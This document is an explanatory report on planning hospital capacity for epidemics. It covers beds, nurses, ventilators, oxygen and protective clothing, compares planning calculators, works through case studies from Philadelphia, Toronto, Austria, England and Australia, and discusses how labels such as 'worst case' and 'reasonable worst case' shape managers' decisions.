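A planner using the simple rule would prepare about 50 per cent too many beds in the pessimistic scenario. Planners can also tell which scenario is under way sooner from daily admissions than from occupancy. On day 7, admissions are 59 per cent higher in the pessimistic scenario than in the optimistic one, while occupancy is only 18 per cent higher.

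When admissions fall, the simple rule underestimates how many beds are needed. If admissions halved over the 21 days, from 20 a day to 10, the rule would give 80 beds, while patients would still occupy about 105. A hospital that relied on the rule would close its extra beds too early.

The formula wrongly assumes that patients leave at a constant rate. If every patient in the region stayed exactly 8 days, the same as the current mean, the pessimistic scenario would fill 497 beds on day 21 instead of 423. The true number depends on how much stays vary, and a hospital with its own records can estimate it by simulation.

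The mean stay is easy to get wrong. Early in an epidemic, the patients who have already left are mostly those with short stays, so an average of completed stays is too low. Tobin and colleagues therefore used a method that also accounts for patients still in hospital. An average from a large dataset can instead be too high. *Importance of patient bed pathways and length of stay differences* modelled bed occupancy in England using stays from a national study of Covid-19 patients, and overestimated it in every region. The ward stays that best matched the real counts were shorter than the national average in every region, and they differed between regions. Planners can make the same check by running the formula over the past month and adjusting the stay until the result matches the beds they counted.

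### Intensive care and nurses

Suppose 12 per cent of the epidemic patients in the region's hospitals on any day are in intensive care. That is 19, 31 or 51 patients on day 21, depending on the scenario. The 12 per cent is a share of occupied beds. If intensive care patients stay longer than others, their share of admissions is lower, and a planner who confuses the two shares will get the wrong number of beds.

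Each of these patients needs one nurse at all times. A full-time nurse is contracted for 37.5 of the week's 168 hours, and about 20 per cent of that time goes on holidays, training and ordinary sickness. Covering one patient round the clock therefore takes 168 ÷ 37.5 ÷ 0.8 = 5.6 full-time nurses. The region needs about 106 intensive care nurses in the optimistic scenario, 174 in the middle one and 286 in the pessimistic one. Its 50 staffed intensive care beds imply that it employs about 280, so the pessimistic scenario would leave no nurses for patients with other illnesses.

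Staff also catch the disease. Christen, D'Aeth and colleagues (2020), in *Strengthening hospital capacity for the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated that 8.1 per cent of nurses and 14 per cent of doctors in England were absent because of Covid-19 in early April 2020, based on a press report and a survey. With 8.1 per cent of its nurses absent, the region would need to employ 311 to have 286 at work. Planners should probably assume a higher absence rate in the pessimistic scenario than in the optimistic one, since more infections in the community mean more infected nurses.

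Wards need more nurses in total than intensive care does. Christen and colleagues used a guideline of one nurse for every five ward beds. At that ratio, the region's 372 epidemic ward patients in the pessimistic scenario need 74 nurses on duty and about 417 on the payroll.

Hospitals can reduce all these figures by giving each nurse more patients. At two intensive care patients per nurse, the pessimistic scenario needs 143 nurses instead of 286. The NHS relaxed its ratios in spring 2020, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* quotes an intensive care nurse who then found that "all you have time to do is to manage the alarms". A plan that relies on giving each nurse more patients should state the ratio next to the number of beds, because the same 51 beds provide worse care with fewer nurses.

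### Ventilators, oxygen and protective clothing

Most calculators estimate ventilators by multiplying the number of intensive care patients by a fixed ratio. *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* compared the ratios in three American calculators, which were between 0.54 and 0.66, with what US states reported from April 2020 to March 2021. The average ratio across states varied between about 0.4 and 0.75 over that period, so all three calculators were reasonable on average, but individual states differed widely. In some states the ratio exceeded 1, because patients were on ventilators outside intensive care. In the invented region's pessimistic scenario, ratios of 0.4 and 0.75 give 20 and 38 ventilators for the same 51 patients. A planner should keep both numbers in the plan, since one is almost twice the other.

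Oxygen needs a different calculation, because a hospital can run short of flow even when its tank is full. If half of the region's ward patients need 10 litres a minute and all its intensive care patients need 20, the region uses about 1,100 litres a minute in the optimistic scenario and 2,900 in the pessimistic one. The regional total is of little use by itself, because each hospital's pipes have to carry the flow for its own patients.

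Staff use up gowns, masks and gloves, so planners need enough for the whole period, whereas the number of beds needed depends on the busiest day. Over the 21 days, the region's patients spend about 3,360 days in bed in the optimistic scenario, 4,080 in the middle one and 5,170 in the pessimistic one. If staff use 20 gowns per patient per day (an invented figure), they need about 67,000, 82,000 or 103,000 gowns, respectively. The pessimistic scenario requires 2.6 times as many beds on the last day as the optimistic one, but only 1.5 times as many gowns over the three weeks.

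The number of gowns used per patient depends on hospital policy as well as on the disease. Staff may change gowns at every contact or wear one for all their visits to the same patient. Planners call daily consumption the burn rate. *COVID-19 Models for Hospital Surge Capacity Planning* describes a free spreadsheet that uses admission rates and lengths of stay to project the burn rate and the need for beds and critical equipment for up to 30 days.

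### J-IDEA and patients with other illnesses

The ratios of Christen and colleagues come from the J-IDEA planner, a spreadsheet their team at Imperial College London released in April 2020. The user enters the number of existing beds, ventilators, nurses and doctors, the number of patients with other illnesses, and the number of epidemic patients on a given day. J-IDEA then calculates how much of each resource is spare or missing, before and after measures such as opening field hospitals or cancelling operations. It contains no epidemic model, so the number of epidemic patients has to come from a scenario. It also leaves out protective clothing.

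Christen and colleagues used England as their example:

| | Critical care | General wards |
|---|---|---|
| Beds | 4,123 | 99,935 |
| Patients with other illnesses | 3,423 | 91,971 |
| Covid-19 patients | 1,480 | 7,770 |
| Beds spare or missing | 780 missing | 194 spare |
| With new field hospitals | 280 missing | 8,194 spare |

A shortage of nurses limited the usefulness of the field hospitals. At one nurse per critical care bed, England was already about 500 nurses short, and the hospitals' 500 new beds doubled the shortage. Ventilators were plentiful by comparison. Christen and colleagues assumed that 63 per cent of Covid-19 patients in critical care and 43 per cent of other critical care patients needed a ventilator, which comes to about 2,400 of the reported 8,175 machines. On those figures, England could have ventilated about 5,800 more patients if it had had the beds and nurses for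 them. A planner who had made this calculation before ordering would have put training nurses ahead of buying ventilators.

The example probably overstates the shortage, because it keeps the number of other patients at its pre-pandemic level. Hospitals can postpone operations. Some people also stay away because they fear infection or don't want to be a burden, and a lockdown may reduce road accidents. J-IDEA lets users change these assumptions, but its documentation contains two sets of figures for how many occupied beds are freed by cancelling planned operations. The first is 30 per cent in critical care and 41 per cent on the wards, and the second is 26 and 13 per cent. Either would cover the critical care shortage, but the ward figures differ by more than 25,000 beds, so a hospital should use its own records of planned operations.

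Freeing beds also does harm that J-IDEA leaves out. Christen and colleagues warn that cancelled operations lead to more illness and possibly deaths, and that it is not obvious that the patients who get the beds benefit more than those who lose them. In the invented region, the optimistic scenario leaves 31 of the 50 intensive care beds for other patients, the middle one 19 and the pessimistic one none. At England's occupancy before the pandemic, those patients would fill about 42 beds, so the region would have to turn some of them away even in the optimistic scenario.

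### CHIME

CHIME, a tool from the University of Pennsylvania's health system, combines an epidemic model with a bed calculation. The health system's data scientists built it in two days after managers asked for projections, according to Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues in *Locally Informed Simulation to Predict Hospital Capacity Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. CHIME divides the population into people who are susceptible, people who are infected, and people who have recovered or died. It assumes that fixed shares of infected people need hospital care, intensive care and ventilation, each for a typical number of days.

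On 23 March 2020 the team applied it to three Philadelphia hospitals that served about 15 per cent of a population of 4.1 million. They had 13 Covid-19 patients. The scenarios differed in how fast infections doubled. The best case used ten days, as in South Korea, and the worst used two, as in Italy. These are the most beds and ventilators that Covid-19 patients would need at one time:

| | Existing capacity | Best case (10 days) | Base case (6 days) | Worst case (2 days) |
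|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds | 1,045 | 3,131 | 4,467 | 12,650 |
| Intensive care beds | 253 | 338 | 487 | 1,608 |
| Ventilators | 183 | 118 | 170 | 599 |

The steady-state rule gives nearly the same result at the peak, when admissions have stopped growing. In the base case, admissions peak at 386 a day and patients stay 12 days, so hospitals need 4,632 beds. For intensive care, 61 admissions a day and a stay of 8 days require 488 beds.

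Even the best case gave a 99.6 per cent chance of exceeding the capacity of ordinary beds, so the managers did not need to know which scenario was right. They cancelled planned surgery and declined some transfers from other hospitals before they were under strain. They also persuaded the state to exempt a half-built hospital tower from its ban on construction, so that 119 beds could open during the surge instead of 15 months later. The decision about ventilators was harder, because the chance of running out was 10 per cent in the best case, 50 per cent in the base case and 100 per cent in the worst.

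Weissman and colleagues counted only Covid-19 patients, so they expected their figures to understate total demand. But their scenarios represented social distancing only as slower doubling, so in all three the epidemic grew until it began to run out of people to infect. Even the "best case" was therefore an uncontrolled epidemic, and the finding that beds would almost certainly run out depended on the assumption that restrictions would not stop growth.

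### How much calculators disagree

Calculators can give very different estimates of equipment needs for the same epidemic. In *Challenge of forecasting demand of medical resources and supplies during a pandemic*, Kamar, Maalouf and colleagues (2021) entered the same projected infections for Lebanon into three calculators: CHIME, a World Health Organization (WHO) tool, and one from their own hospital in Beirut. These are the results for a scenario in which distancing reduced contacts by 30 per cent. The figures for beds and ventilators are peaks, and those for gowns are daily averages over 200 days.

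| | Available | CHIME | WHO | Beirut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds | 9,435 | 4,016 | 2,665 | 4,896 |
| Intensive care beds | 1,569 | 912 | 2,665 | 1,224 |
| Ventilators | 687 | 602 | 266 | 1,224 |
| Gowns per day | not known | 1,610,456 | 535,175 | 45,709 |

CHIME's estimates implied that Lebanon had enough beds and ventilators, while the Beirut calculator showed a shortage of 537 ventilators and the WHO tool a shortage of 1,096 intensive care beds. Much of the difference comes from definitions. In the WHO tool, every severe or critical patient goes to intensive care but only the critical ones are ventilated, while in the Beirut calculator everyone in intensive care is ventilated. Kamar and colleagues recommend using more than one calculator, which reveals such differences. Averaging the results would mix the definitions, so a planner does better to find out which one matches local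 practice.

*Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* tested calculators in a similar way, using the true numbers of cases, deaths or patients as inputs. For the whole United States in the winter of 2020/21, the WHO tool put peak weekly demand at about 7 million gowns. A calculator from Johns Hopkins University put it at 3 billion, roughly 70,000 gowns a day for every American hospital. The WHO tool started from reported cases, while the Johns Hopkins calculator started from deaths and used fixed ratios to work back to intensive care patients, hospital patients and cases, so errors in the ratios multiplied. Calculators that start from the number of patients in hospital need fewer such conversions.

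The error in each gown estimate was unknown because there were no public data on gown use. Test kit estimates could be roughly checked against manufacturers' shipments, which mostly fell between the WHO tool's figure for testing only severe and vulnerable patients and its figure for testing everyone with suspected Covid-19. *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* concludes that errors "perhaps of the order of 100%" are possible once errors in the epidemic model are included. A hospital can remove part of that error with little effort by counting the gowns one ward uses in a week and dividing by the number of patients on the ward.

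### From a region to a single hospital

A hospital that takes a tenth of a region's patients needs to plan for more than a tenth of the region's beds, because random variation is proportionally larger when numbers are small. *A stochastic programming approach for dynamic allocation of bed capacity* assumes that patients arrive at random and that a fixed proportion of them goes to each hospital. The number of occupied beds then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean.

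In the invented region's middle scenario, mean occupancy is 256 beds with a standard deviation of 16, so occupancy will usually be between 224 and 288. A hospital with a tenth of the patients has a mean of about 26 and a standard deviation of 5, so its range is 16 to 36. The region should allow for 12 per cent more patients than its mean, while the hospital should allow for 40 per cent more. If ten such hospitals each prepared 36 beds, they would have a total of 360, which is 72 more than the region would need if patients could move freely between hospitals.

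Patient numbers in real hospitals vary more than chance alone would predict. Johnson, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning*, studied Covid-19 wards at two Vancouver hospitals. During the second and third waves, these wards held an average of about 30 patients a day with a standard deviation of 12, where chance alone would give between 5 and 6. The rise and fall of the waves explains part of the difference. Hospitals in one city also serve different populations, and a local outbreak may send most of its patients to one of them. The Vancouver hospitals kept confirmed and suspected cases on separate wards, so an empty bed on one ward was not always available to a patient meant for the other.

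Similarly, Tobin and colleagues' forecasts for Australian states and territories tended to be worse in smaller ones, such as the Northern Territory (about 250,000 people), than in New South Wales (8.1 million). They suspect that a few unusually long or short stays had a larger effect where admissions were low. But they had data on length of stay only from New South Wales and applied them everywhere, which would also have favoured that state's forecasts.

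### Two hospitals in Toronto

St. Michael's Hospital and St. Joseph's Health Centre, two Toronto hospitals in the same network, went through the whole conversion in March 2020. Early that month, the network's emergency team asked modellers how many patients to expect. The team received preliminary results on 4 March and, later in the month, an updated projection for the six weeks from 25 March to 6 May. The Greater Toronto Area has 6 million people and 40 acute hospitals, and had 544 diagnosed cases by 25 March.

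The modellers kept only simulated epidemics whose detected cases per person, 30 days after the outbreak began, lay between those of Hong Kong and Lombardy. From these they chose a small, slow epidemic at the lower quartile of peak infections and a large, fast one at the upper quartile. They added a default scenario with a reproduction number of 2.4, which resembled Toronto's cases up to that time. In the default, 5.5 per cent of infected people needed hospital care, compared with 10.4 per cent in the large epidemic. Even the default was pessimistic, because the modellers assumed that distancing reduced contacts by only 20 per cent and that no further measures followed.

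To get from the city to each hospital, the modellers used its share of admissions in 2019. St. Michael's had taken 4.5 per cent of the area's ward admissions and St. Joseph's 3.9 per cent. In intensive care the shares were 8.7 and 2.3 per cent. The modellers then added the usual number of other patients and compared the total with each hospital's capacity. In the small epidemic, both hospitals had enough beds. In the default scenario, they would need the following by 6 May:

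| | St. Michael's | St. Joseph's |
|---|---|---|
| Ward capacity | 405 beds | 407 beds |
| Ward beds to free | 150 | 104 |
| Cut in ward care for other patients | 38% | 28% |
| Intensive care capacity | 71 beds | 32 beds |
| Change needed in intensive care | 40 new beds | 1 bed freed, a 6% cut in other care |

The two hospitals have almost the same number of ward beds, but one needed 40 new intensive care beds and the other had to free one. If the network had divided the intensive care beds by hospital size, it would have put many in the wrong hospital.

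The projections depended more on how the epidemic spread in the city than on how severe the disease was. In the default scenario, St. Michael's would have 156 Covid-19 patients on its wards and 55 in intensive care on 6 May. If far more people with mild symptoms isolated themselves, the figures would fall to 31 and 12. The hospital could do little to change the spread, but it could watch whether the city's testing and isolation were improving.

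Until 11 April, the number of Covid-19 patients stayed within 20 of the default projection in every unit at both hospitals. This is limited evidence of the projection's accuracy, because there were few patients at first, so a difference of 20 could be proportionally large, and many of those patients were already infected when the projection began. After 11 April, projected and actual numbers diverged widely, probably because the city's restrictions took effect and some care-home residents with severe infections did not go to hospital, in line with their wishes. Both would have lowered demand.

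Neither hospital ran out of beds. Both had cancelled non-essential surgery and reduced their outpatient clinics, and fewer people came in with other illnesses. The projection was most accurate over the first two and a half weeks, which was long enough to postpone operations and set up a separate Covid-19 service. The hospitals needed a new projection by mid-April for anything that took longer to arrange.

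## Labelling scenarios for decision-makers

Most managers see a scenario only as a name above a column of numbers. The name affects how likely they think the scenario is, even if nobody has estimated its probability. Planners have used at least six kinds of name: best and worst case, optimistic and pessimistic, lower and higher, most likely, reasonable worst case, and neutral letters or numbers.

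The invented region's four scenarios show how a manager could misread each kind of label. Experts there gave the optimistic scenario a probability of 42 per cent, the two middle scenarios 28 and 18 per cent, and the pessimistic scenario 12 per cent. In the pessimistic scenario, 16 patients a day go to intensive care. Planners might give that scenario any of the labels below except "most likely".

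| Label | What a manager may assume | What is true in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Nothing worse can happen | One more week of growth would mean 32 patients a day instead of 16 |
| Pessimistic | It is unlikely | It is, at 12 per cent, but planners might use the same word at 40 per cent |
| Higher | Demand will probably fall between this and the lower scenario | The two scenarios in between have a combined chance of 46 per cent |
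| Most likely | It will probably happen | This is the optimistic scenario, and there is a 58 per cent chance that demand will be higher |
| Reasonable worst case | Officials expect it, or it is a safe upper limit | There is an 88 per cent chance of a milder scenario, and a small chance of something worse |
| Scenario D | All four are equally likely, or A to D run from mild to severe | The probabilities range from 12 to 42 per cent |

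"Best case" and "worst case" are the riskiest of these labels because in ordinary speech they mean the limits of what can happen. Demand at the three Philadelphia hospitals, for example, could have been lower than in the "best case". "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" are safer because they describe the assumptions, although a manager may dismiss a pessimistic scenario as the modeller's own pessimism.

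The labels "lower" and "higher" imply the least about a scenario. The Scottish Government's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): modelling the epidemic (issue no. 29)* charted the number of people in hospital and the demand for intensive care beds under a Lower and a Higher scenario. A manager who reads "Higher" learns only that the other scenario has fewer patients, and has no reason to treat it as the maximum demand. But readers who see two lines on a chart may be tempted to plan for a point halfway between them, which may match no scenario. The label should also name the quantity, because a variant that spreads faster but causes milder illness could be the higher scenario for infections and the lower one for intensive care.

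The Welsh Government's *Science Research Evidence* (2025) labels one scenario "most likely" and shows how much pressure it would put on admissions, emergency departments and family doctors in each week of the winter of 2025/26. A scenario can be the most likely of several and still have a probability well below a half, so modellers should give the probability if they have one. Whether hospitals should plan on that scenario is a separate decision.

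### The reasonable worst case

Official definitions of the British label "reasonable worst case" differ. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* defines it as the worst plausible form of a risk, and includes such a scenario for each acute health risk that could affect the country over the next five years.

In May 2020 SPI-M-O used a looser definition. It described the reasonable worst case as a plausible, "stretching and challenging" scenario. SPI-M-O said that planning for this scenario should prepare the country for most forms the epidemic could take, but that it could not rule out higher demand. A hospital manager who knew only the stricter definition might treat the scenario as an upper limit on demand.

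The scenarios developed over nine days. In SPI-M-O's *Planning scenarios and current estimates of severity and length of stay* (2020), dated 11 May, there were only two, both with infections levelling off. The modellers told readers not to treat either as a reasonable worst case, because demand could turn out considerably higher or lower. By 20 May there were five:

| Scenario | Reproduction number |
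|---|---|
| i | Settles at 1 in mid-May |
| ii | Settles at 1 on 1 June |
| iii | Settles at 1 on 1 July |
| iv | Rises to 1.7 for four weeks from 1 June, falls to 0.7 when restrictions return, then settles at 1 |
| v | Follows the same course as iv, starting on 1 July |

The first three scenarios differ only in the level at which hospital demand settles. England would have about 660 new Covid-19 patients in hospital a day under scenario i and 430 under scenario ii, because infections would have about two more weeks to fall under scenario ii.

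Scenario v produced smaller peaks than scenario iv in every model, because its infections would fall for another month before they started to grow. SPI-M-O and the Cabinet Office chose scenario iv as the reasonable worst case. Although the numerals look neutral, a reader could easily take i to v as running from mild to severe.

They then had to choose whose numbers to use, because four academic groups had modelled it. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine projected about twice as much demand as the others, mainly because it assumed more infections on 1 June. SPI-M-O set that result aside as extremely negative. The model from Bristol and Exeter was too simple to supply the breakdowns that planners needed. Warwick's was slightly more pessimistic than Imperial College's and could provide regional figures, so SPI-M-O used Warwick's. Over 16 weeks it gave 134,000 new hospital patients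 and 59,000 deaths across the UK, with almost 4,000 intensive care beds occupied at the peak. (Where these figures differ from those in a paper of the following day, the later ones take precedence.)

The label "reasonable" therefore depended on a judgement about how many people were already infected and on which model could produce the right tables. A hospital that prepared for exactly this scenario would have had too few beds if the London group had been right, or if the reproduction number had risen to 2, as in the advisers' more pessimistic test.

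Scenario iv also includes a government response, which people may not expect of a "worst case". Restrictions return after four weeks, and the size of the peak depends on that. SPI-M-O warned that a smaller rise in transmission might be harder to notice and so bring a later response, with considerably larger effects. For example, if each infection takes five days to pass on and immunity is ignored, infections multiply by about 20 in four weeks at a reproduction number of 1.7. At 1.2, they multiply by only about 8 in eight weeks, but by about 60 in 16 weeks. A scenario labelled "low transmission" could therefore fill more beds than one labelled "high transmission" if officials took much longer to react.

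### Austria's upper bounds

Austria gave its hospital managers a number for each level of risk instead of a named scenario. From April 2020, three modelling teams produced a joint weekly forecast for the government, and the health ministry published it on its website. The teams forecast cases for the next 8 to 14 days. From these they estimated how many ward and intensive care beds Covid-19 patients would need over 21 days, nationally and in each of the nine states.

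Each estimate of bed demand had a 68 per cent and a 95 per cent range. A manager could choose an acceptable risk of running short and reserve beds up to the matching upper bound. If the ranges are accurate and demand is as likely to fall above them as below, demand will exceed the upper bound of the 68 per cent range about one time in six and the upper bound of the 95 per cent range one time in 40.

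Suppose forecasters in the invented region expect 256 occupied beds in three weeks, with upper bounds of 294 and 337. Hospital networks can choose between these bounds without deciding what "pessimistic" means. A network that can quickly borrow beds from its neighbours might reserve 294, while one with no help nearby might reserve 337, leaving 43 fewer beds for other patients.

The weekly report also included a short commentary on what was affecting the numbers, such as tourists returning from high-risk areas in late August. It gave managers and ministers a fixed threshold for comparison as well, because an official commission had judged that intensive care could cope as long as Covid-19 patients took up no more than 33 per cent of all its beds.

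On 30 October 2020 the consortium forecast that the number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care would rise from 263 to 681 within 15 days, enough to fill 34 per cent of the country's 2,007 intensive care beds. The health minister cited this forecast when calling for a second lockdown. The actual number on 14 November was 585, lower than forecast perhaps partly because restrictions had begun early that month. It peaked at 709 on 25 November, by which time intensive care had reached the limit the consortium had warned about.

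The ranges were less dependable when the epidemic changed pace. The modellers calculated them from the errors in their past forecasts, so a few quiet weeks could make the ranges too narrow. The forecast for the week to 25 October 2020 badly underestimated the rise in cases, and the ranges widened only afterwards.

The consortium deliberately published no long-term scenarios, arguing that policy-makers and other non-specialists find it hard to distinguish a forecast with a stated level of certainty from a hypothetical "what if". It also objected to governments presenting worst cases to the public as the baseline. In spring 2020, for example, Austria's chancellor said that everyone would soon know someone who had died of Covid-19. The statement was based on an outside group's worst-case scenario of 100,000 deaths, about 1.1 per cent of the population.

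This caution has a drawback, because hospitals need scenarios for decisions that reach beyond three weeks. Austrian officials also kept asking the modellers what would happen if they introduced a particular measure, which is a request for a scenario. Publishing both forecasts and scenarios is probably better for hospitals, provided they appear on separate charts with different headings.

### What to put next to the label

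Any of the six kinds of label can work if readers also get the main assumptions, the date of the latest data, the period the scenario covers and an exact definition of what the numbers count. The Welsh Government's scenarios, for example, count anyone admitted with a flu diagnosis as a flu admission, even if flu was not the main reason. SPI-M-O could not add up its short-term forecasts for the four UK nations because each nation defined its data differently.

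Readers also need to know whether the scenario includes new measures. SPI-M-O's short-term forecasts of May 2020 assumed that the distancing rules in force before 11 May would last until the end of the month, while its scenario iv assumed that restrictions would return in the summer. A planner who doesn't know that a scenario already assumes school closures may lower its numbers again when schools close, and the hospital will then prepare too few beds.

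Finally, a scenario's label should include the conditions that would make it obsolete. In SPI-M-O's scenarios iv and v, the size of the second peak depended mainly on how many people were infected when restrictions eased. The modellers warned that the true number on 1 June might be higher than in any of their models, which would make the peak proportionally higher. Anyone using scenario iv could therefore have checked it in the first week of June, well before the projected peak.

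All this fits into a few lines. In the invented region, the label might read:

> This pessimistic scenario for hospital demand uses data to 1 March and covers the four weeks to 29 March. Infections double weekly until schools close on 8 March, then stop growing. Ten per cent of new patients need intensive care. Admissions reach 160 a day by 22 March. This scenario should be withdrawn if schools stay open, or if the share needing intensive care falls below 7 per cent for a week.

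### England's flu warning of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, NHS England described the number of flu patients already in hospital as a "worst case scenario" for December. *NHS facing ‘worst case scenario’ December amid ‘super flu’ surge* (2025) reported that an average of 2,660 flu patients a day had been in hospital the previous week, 55 per cent more than the week before that. NHS England used the label because this was the highest figure on record for the time of year. The figure was a count of occupied beds and involved no assumptions about the future.

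The record went back only to 2021, when the NHS began publishing such figures, as Simmons pointed out in *Is the superflu really ‘unprecedented’?*. Hospitals had also treated far more flu patients within the past year, with the number passing 5,000 at the end of December 2024, according to NHS England's *Hospital patients with flu quadrupled to over 5000 ahead of new year* (2025). On the day of the warning, the UK Health Security Agency rated flu "medium" on its own scale, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Flu cases rise as data predict ‘record high’ number of urgent repeat* (2025) reported.

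The phrase spread anyway. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, told MPs on 15 December that the data supported it, citing the 55 per cent rise, according to Hansard's *NHS* (2025). A rise of that size is a good reason to worry, but it does not rule out something worse. In The King's Fund's *NHS under unprecedented pressure due to unrelenting flu wave*, the think tank's chief executive, Sarah Woolnough, repeated the phrase but said she could have written the same thing around that time every year since the pandemic, so the phrase does not help a hospital decide what to do differently this winter.

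NHS officials also had a forecast, separate from the label. Julian Redhead, NHS England's national director for urgent care, told Sky News that there were perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 flu patients in hospital and that "the predictions are" for between 5,000 and 8,000. The report, *Up to 8,000 people could need hospital care before flu wave* (Joshi, 2025), opened with a warning that up to 8,000 people could be taken to hospital before the peak. The warning left out the lower figure and changed the number of patients in hospital at one time into the number admitted over several weeks. Redhead gave no date for his forecast, but Simmons wrote on 11 December that internal NHS forecasts had the number rising as high as 8,000 by the end of that week.

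The lower end of the range was consistent with the current trend, while the upper end required much faster growth. The average of 2,660 was for the week of 1 to 7 December, so it describes the situation around 4 December. If the number had kept growing by 55 per cent a week, it would have reached about 5,000 by 14 December. To reach 8,000 by then, it would have had to more than double every week.

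In fact, growth slowed, and the average for the next week was 3,140, a rise of 18 per cent (Tanner, Pickover and Jones, 2025, *Hospitals on 'high alert' as flu cases rise 18% during doctors' strike*). The winter's highest figure was 3,215, in mid-December (The News International, 2026, *NHS urges public to get flu jabs as hospitalization rates surge*). Even the lower end of the forecast was more than 50 per cent too high. The "worst case" for December did not last long as a record, since the average had reached 3,834 by late November 2026 (Kirby and Jones, 2026, *Thousands fill hospital beds as early flu wave sweeps England*).

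There was a hint of the slowdown on the day of the warning. The weekly rate of hospital admissions for flu had risen by 24 per cent, from 8.09 to 10.05 per 100,000 people, while the number of flu patients in hospital had risen by 55 per cent. Because occupancy lags behind admissions, this gap suggested that growth was already slowing, although the two figures come from different data and a single week is weak evidence. Later data also suggested a slowdown. Emergency department attendances for all acute respiratory infections had peaked in the week of 1 to 7 December, according to the UK government's *Influenza in the UK, annual epidemiological report* (2026), but nobody could have recognised the peak until the following weeks' figures arrived.

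NHS England still had good reasons to warn people early. Leon Peto, an infectious diseases consultant, said in The Independent's *Flu cases may be ‘starting to settle’ in some areas* that "nobody really knows" where a flu peak will be until it has passed. In recent winters, flu had peaked in early January or later, so an early rise could have continued for weeks. Hospitals were also about to face a five-day doctors' strike, and patients occupied 94.2 per cent of beds in the week of 8 to 14 December. Vaccines take about two weeks to work, so people had to get one by 11 December to be fully protected by Christmas. Hospitals could reschedule operations they had postponed for a wave that never came, but they would have had little time to free beds if they had waited for proof of a larger wave.

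The warning might also have helped prevent the outcome it described. In NHS England's *Hospitals on high alert amid strikes and winter viruses* (2025), officials attributed the slowdown to higher vaccination rates and to people taking more care around the vulnerable. This can explain only a little of the slowdown. About 306,000 more people had received a vaccine than at the same point a year earlier, on a total of more than 18 million. Anyone vaccinated because of the warning on 11 December was not yet protected in the week when growth slowed. Extra care in response to earlier warnings may have contributed, but the available figures are not enough to tell how much.

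*The New World*'s "The 'super flu' that wasn't" (2026) offers a simpler explanation: people mistook an early season for a severe one. It accepts that the worry was reasonable in early December, but asks whether dire warnings do harm when the outcome is milder. If managers remember the 8,000 and the 3,215, they may discount the next forecast. NHS England could have reduced that risk by saying on 11 December that there would be about 5,000 flu patients by the 14th if the current growth continued, that admissions were growing more slowly, and that hospitals should free beds immediately because the peak might still be weeks away.

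## Choosing the baseline, including a cautiously optimistic one

Planners use the baseline scenario to decide how many beds a hospital should open. To choose it, they need to consider how likely each scenario is, weigh the harm from too few beds against the harm from too many, and ask how soon they could correct a mistake.

In the invented region, epidemic patients will occupy 160 beds after 21 days in the optimistic scenario, 256 in the middle one and 423 in the pessimistic one. Suppose experts there give the optimistic scenario a probability of 50 per cent, the middle one 35 per cent and the pessimistic one 15 per cent.

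Planning for the optimistic scenario takes the fewest beds from other patients. Here it is also the most likely scenario, so a planner who wants to be exactly right as often as possible would choose it. But when it is wrong, the region is always short of beds, by either 96 or 263.

Planning for the middle scenario covers demand 85 per cent of the time and is easy to defend in a meeting. However, the middle depends on which other scenarios the modellers wrote, so adding a worse one would move it up without any new evidence. Planners could instead use the probability-weighted average, which is 233 beds, but that treats a missing bed as no worse than an idle one.

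The pessimistic scenario, or a reasonable worst case, protects best against shortages and suits anything the region could not obtain later. As a target for beds, it is usually wasteful, and sometimes no hospital system could reach it. *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach* projects that in a severe influenza pandemic in the United States, patients would need at least 460,000 beds at the peak. Even the best possible use of antiviral drugs would reduce that only to 180,000 to 250,000, which is still more than the country could provide. Officials can use such a scenario to decide how many drugs to stockpile, but not how many beds hospitals should open.

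### Australia's worst case

The Australian Department of Health published a worst case of this kind in April 2020. Its *Impact of COVID-19* (2020) projected that an uncontrolled epidemic would require 35,000 intensive care beds on the worst day. Swannell's *COVID-19* (2020), a press release from the *Medical Journal of Australia*, reported that the country had around 2,200. The government was expanding that to over 7,000.

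The Australian Department of Health called the uncontrolled epidemic the "baseline for the modelling" and added that it was "not a realistic scenario". Modellers often use "baseline" to mean the case they compare interventions against. A hospital manager who planned for this scenario would have looked for almost 33,000 more beds. The department avoided this misunderstanding on its slides by labelling the scenario "Artificial – not a prediction".

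Australia could not have staffed 35,000 intensive care beds. Before the pandemic, it employed 4.91 full-time nurses per intensive care bed (Litton, Huckson and colleagues, 2021, *Increasing ICU capacity to accommodate higher demand during the COVID‐19 pandemic*). At that ratio, it would have needed about 172,000 intensive care nurses.

The worst case was useful for a different decision, whether to restrict contact between people. Moss, Wood and colleagues (2020) describe the model behind it in *Coronavirus Disease Model to Inform Transmission-Reducing Measures and Health System Preparedness, Australia*. They assumed that infections doubled every 6.4 days and that Covid-19 patients could have half of all intensive care beds, and they tested two, three and five times that many beds for them. The largest expansion would have brought the country to about 7,000 beds in total, yet without social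 distancing only 20 to 40 per cent of the patients who needed intensive care would have received it. If distancing cut transmission by a third, three to five times the beds provided enough for every patient who needed one in most simulations.

Australia did restrict contact, and on 6 April it had 448 Covid-19 patients in hospital. *Health and economic costs of early and delayed suppression*, which uses another model, estimates peak demand at about 80 intensive care beds with early restrictions, 3,585 with a three-week delay and more than 80,000 without restrictions. The estimate without restrictions is over twice the government's estimate of 35,000 for a similar uncontrolled epidemic, which is another reason not to base bed orders on a worst case.

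### What makes a baseline cautiously optimistic

A cautiously optimistic baseline uses a favourable value for a driver only if data already support that value, and middle values for the other drivers. It also comes with a reserve, in case demand is higher than expected, and a trigger for opening that reserve. The phrase is not a standard technical term.

Suppose a new treatment in the invented region has shortened the mean stay from 8 days to 7, and discharge records already show the change. Planners there can use 7 days. They have no evidence that admissions will stay flat, so they assume, as in the middle scenario, that admissions double over 21 days. The bed formula then gives 230 beds, 26 fewer than in the middle scenario. The pessimistic scenario, with the old stay of 8 days, needs another 193 beds, which become the reserve. The planners choose the wards, name the staff and list the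 operations they would postpone, but other patients keep using the beds until the trigger is reached.

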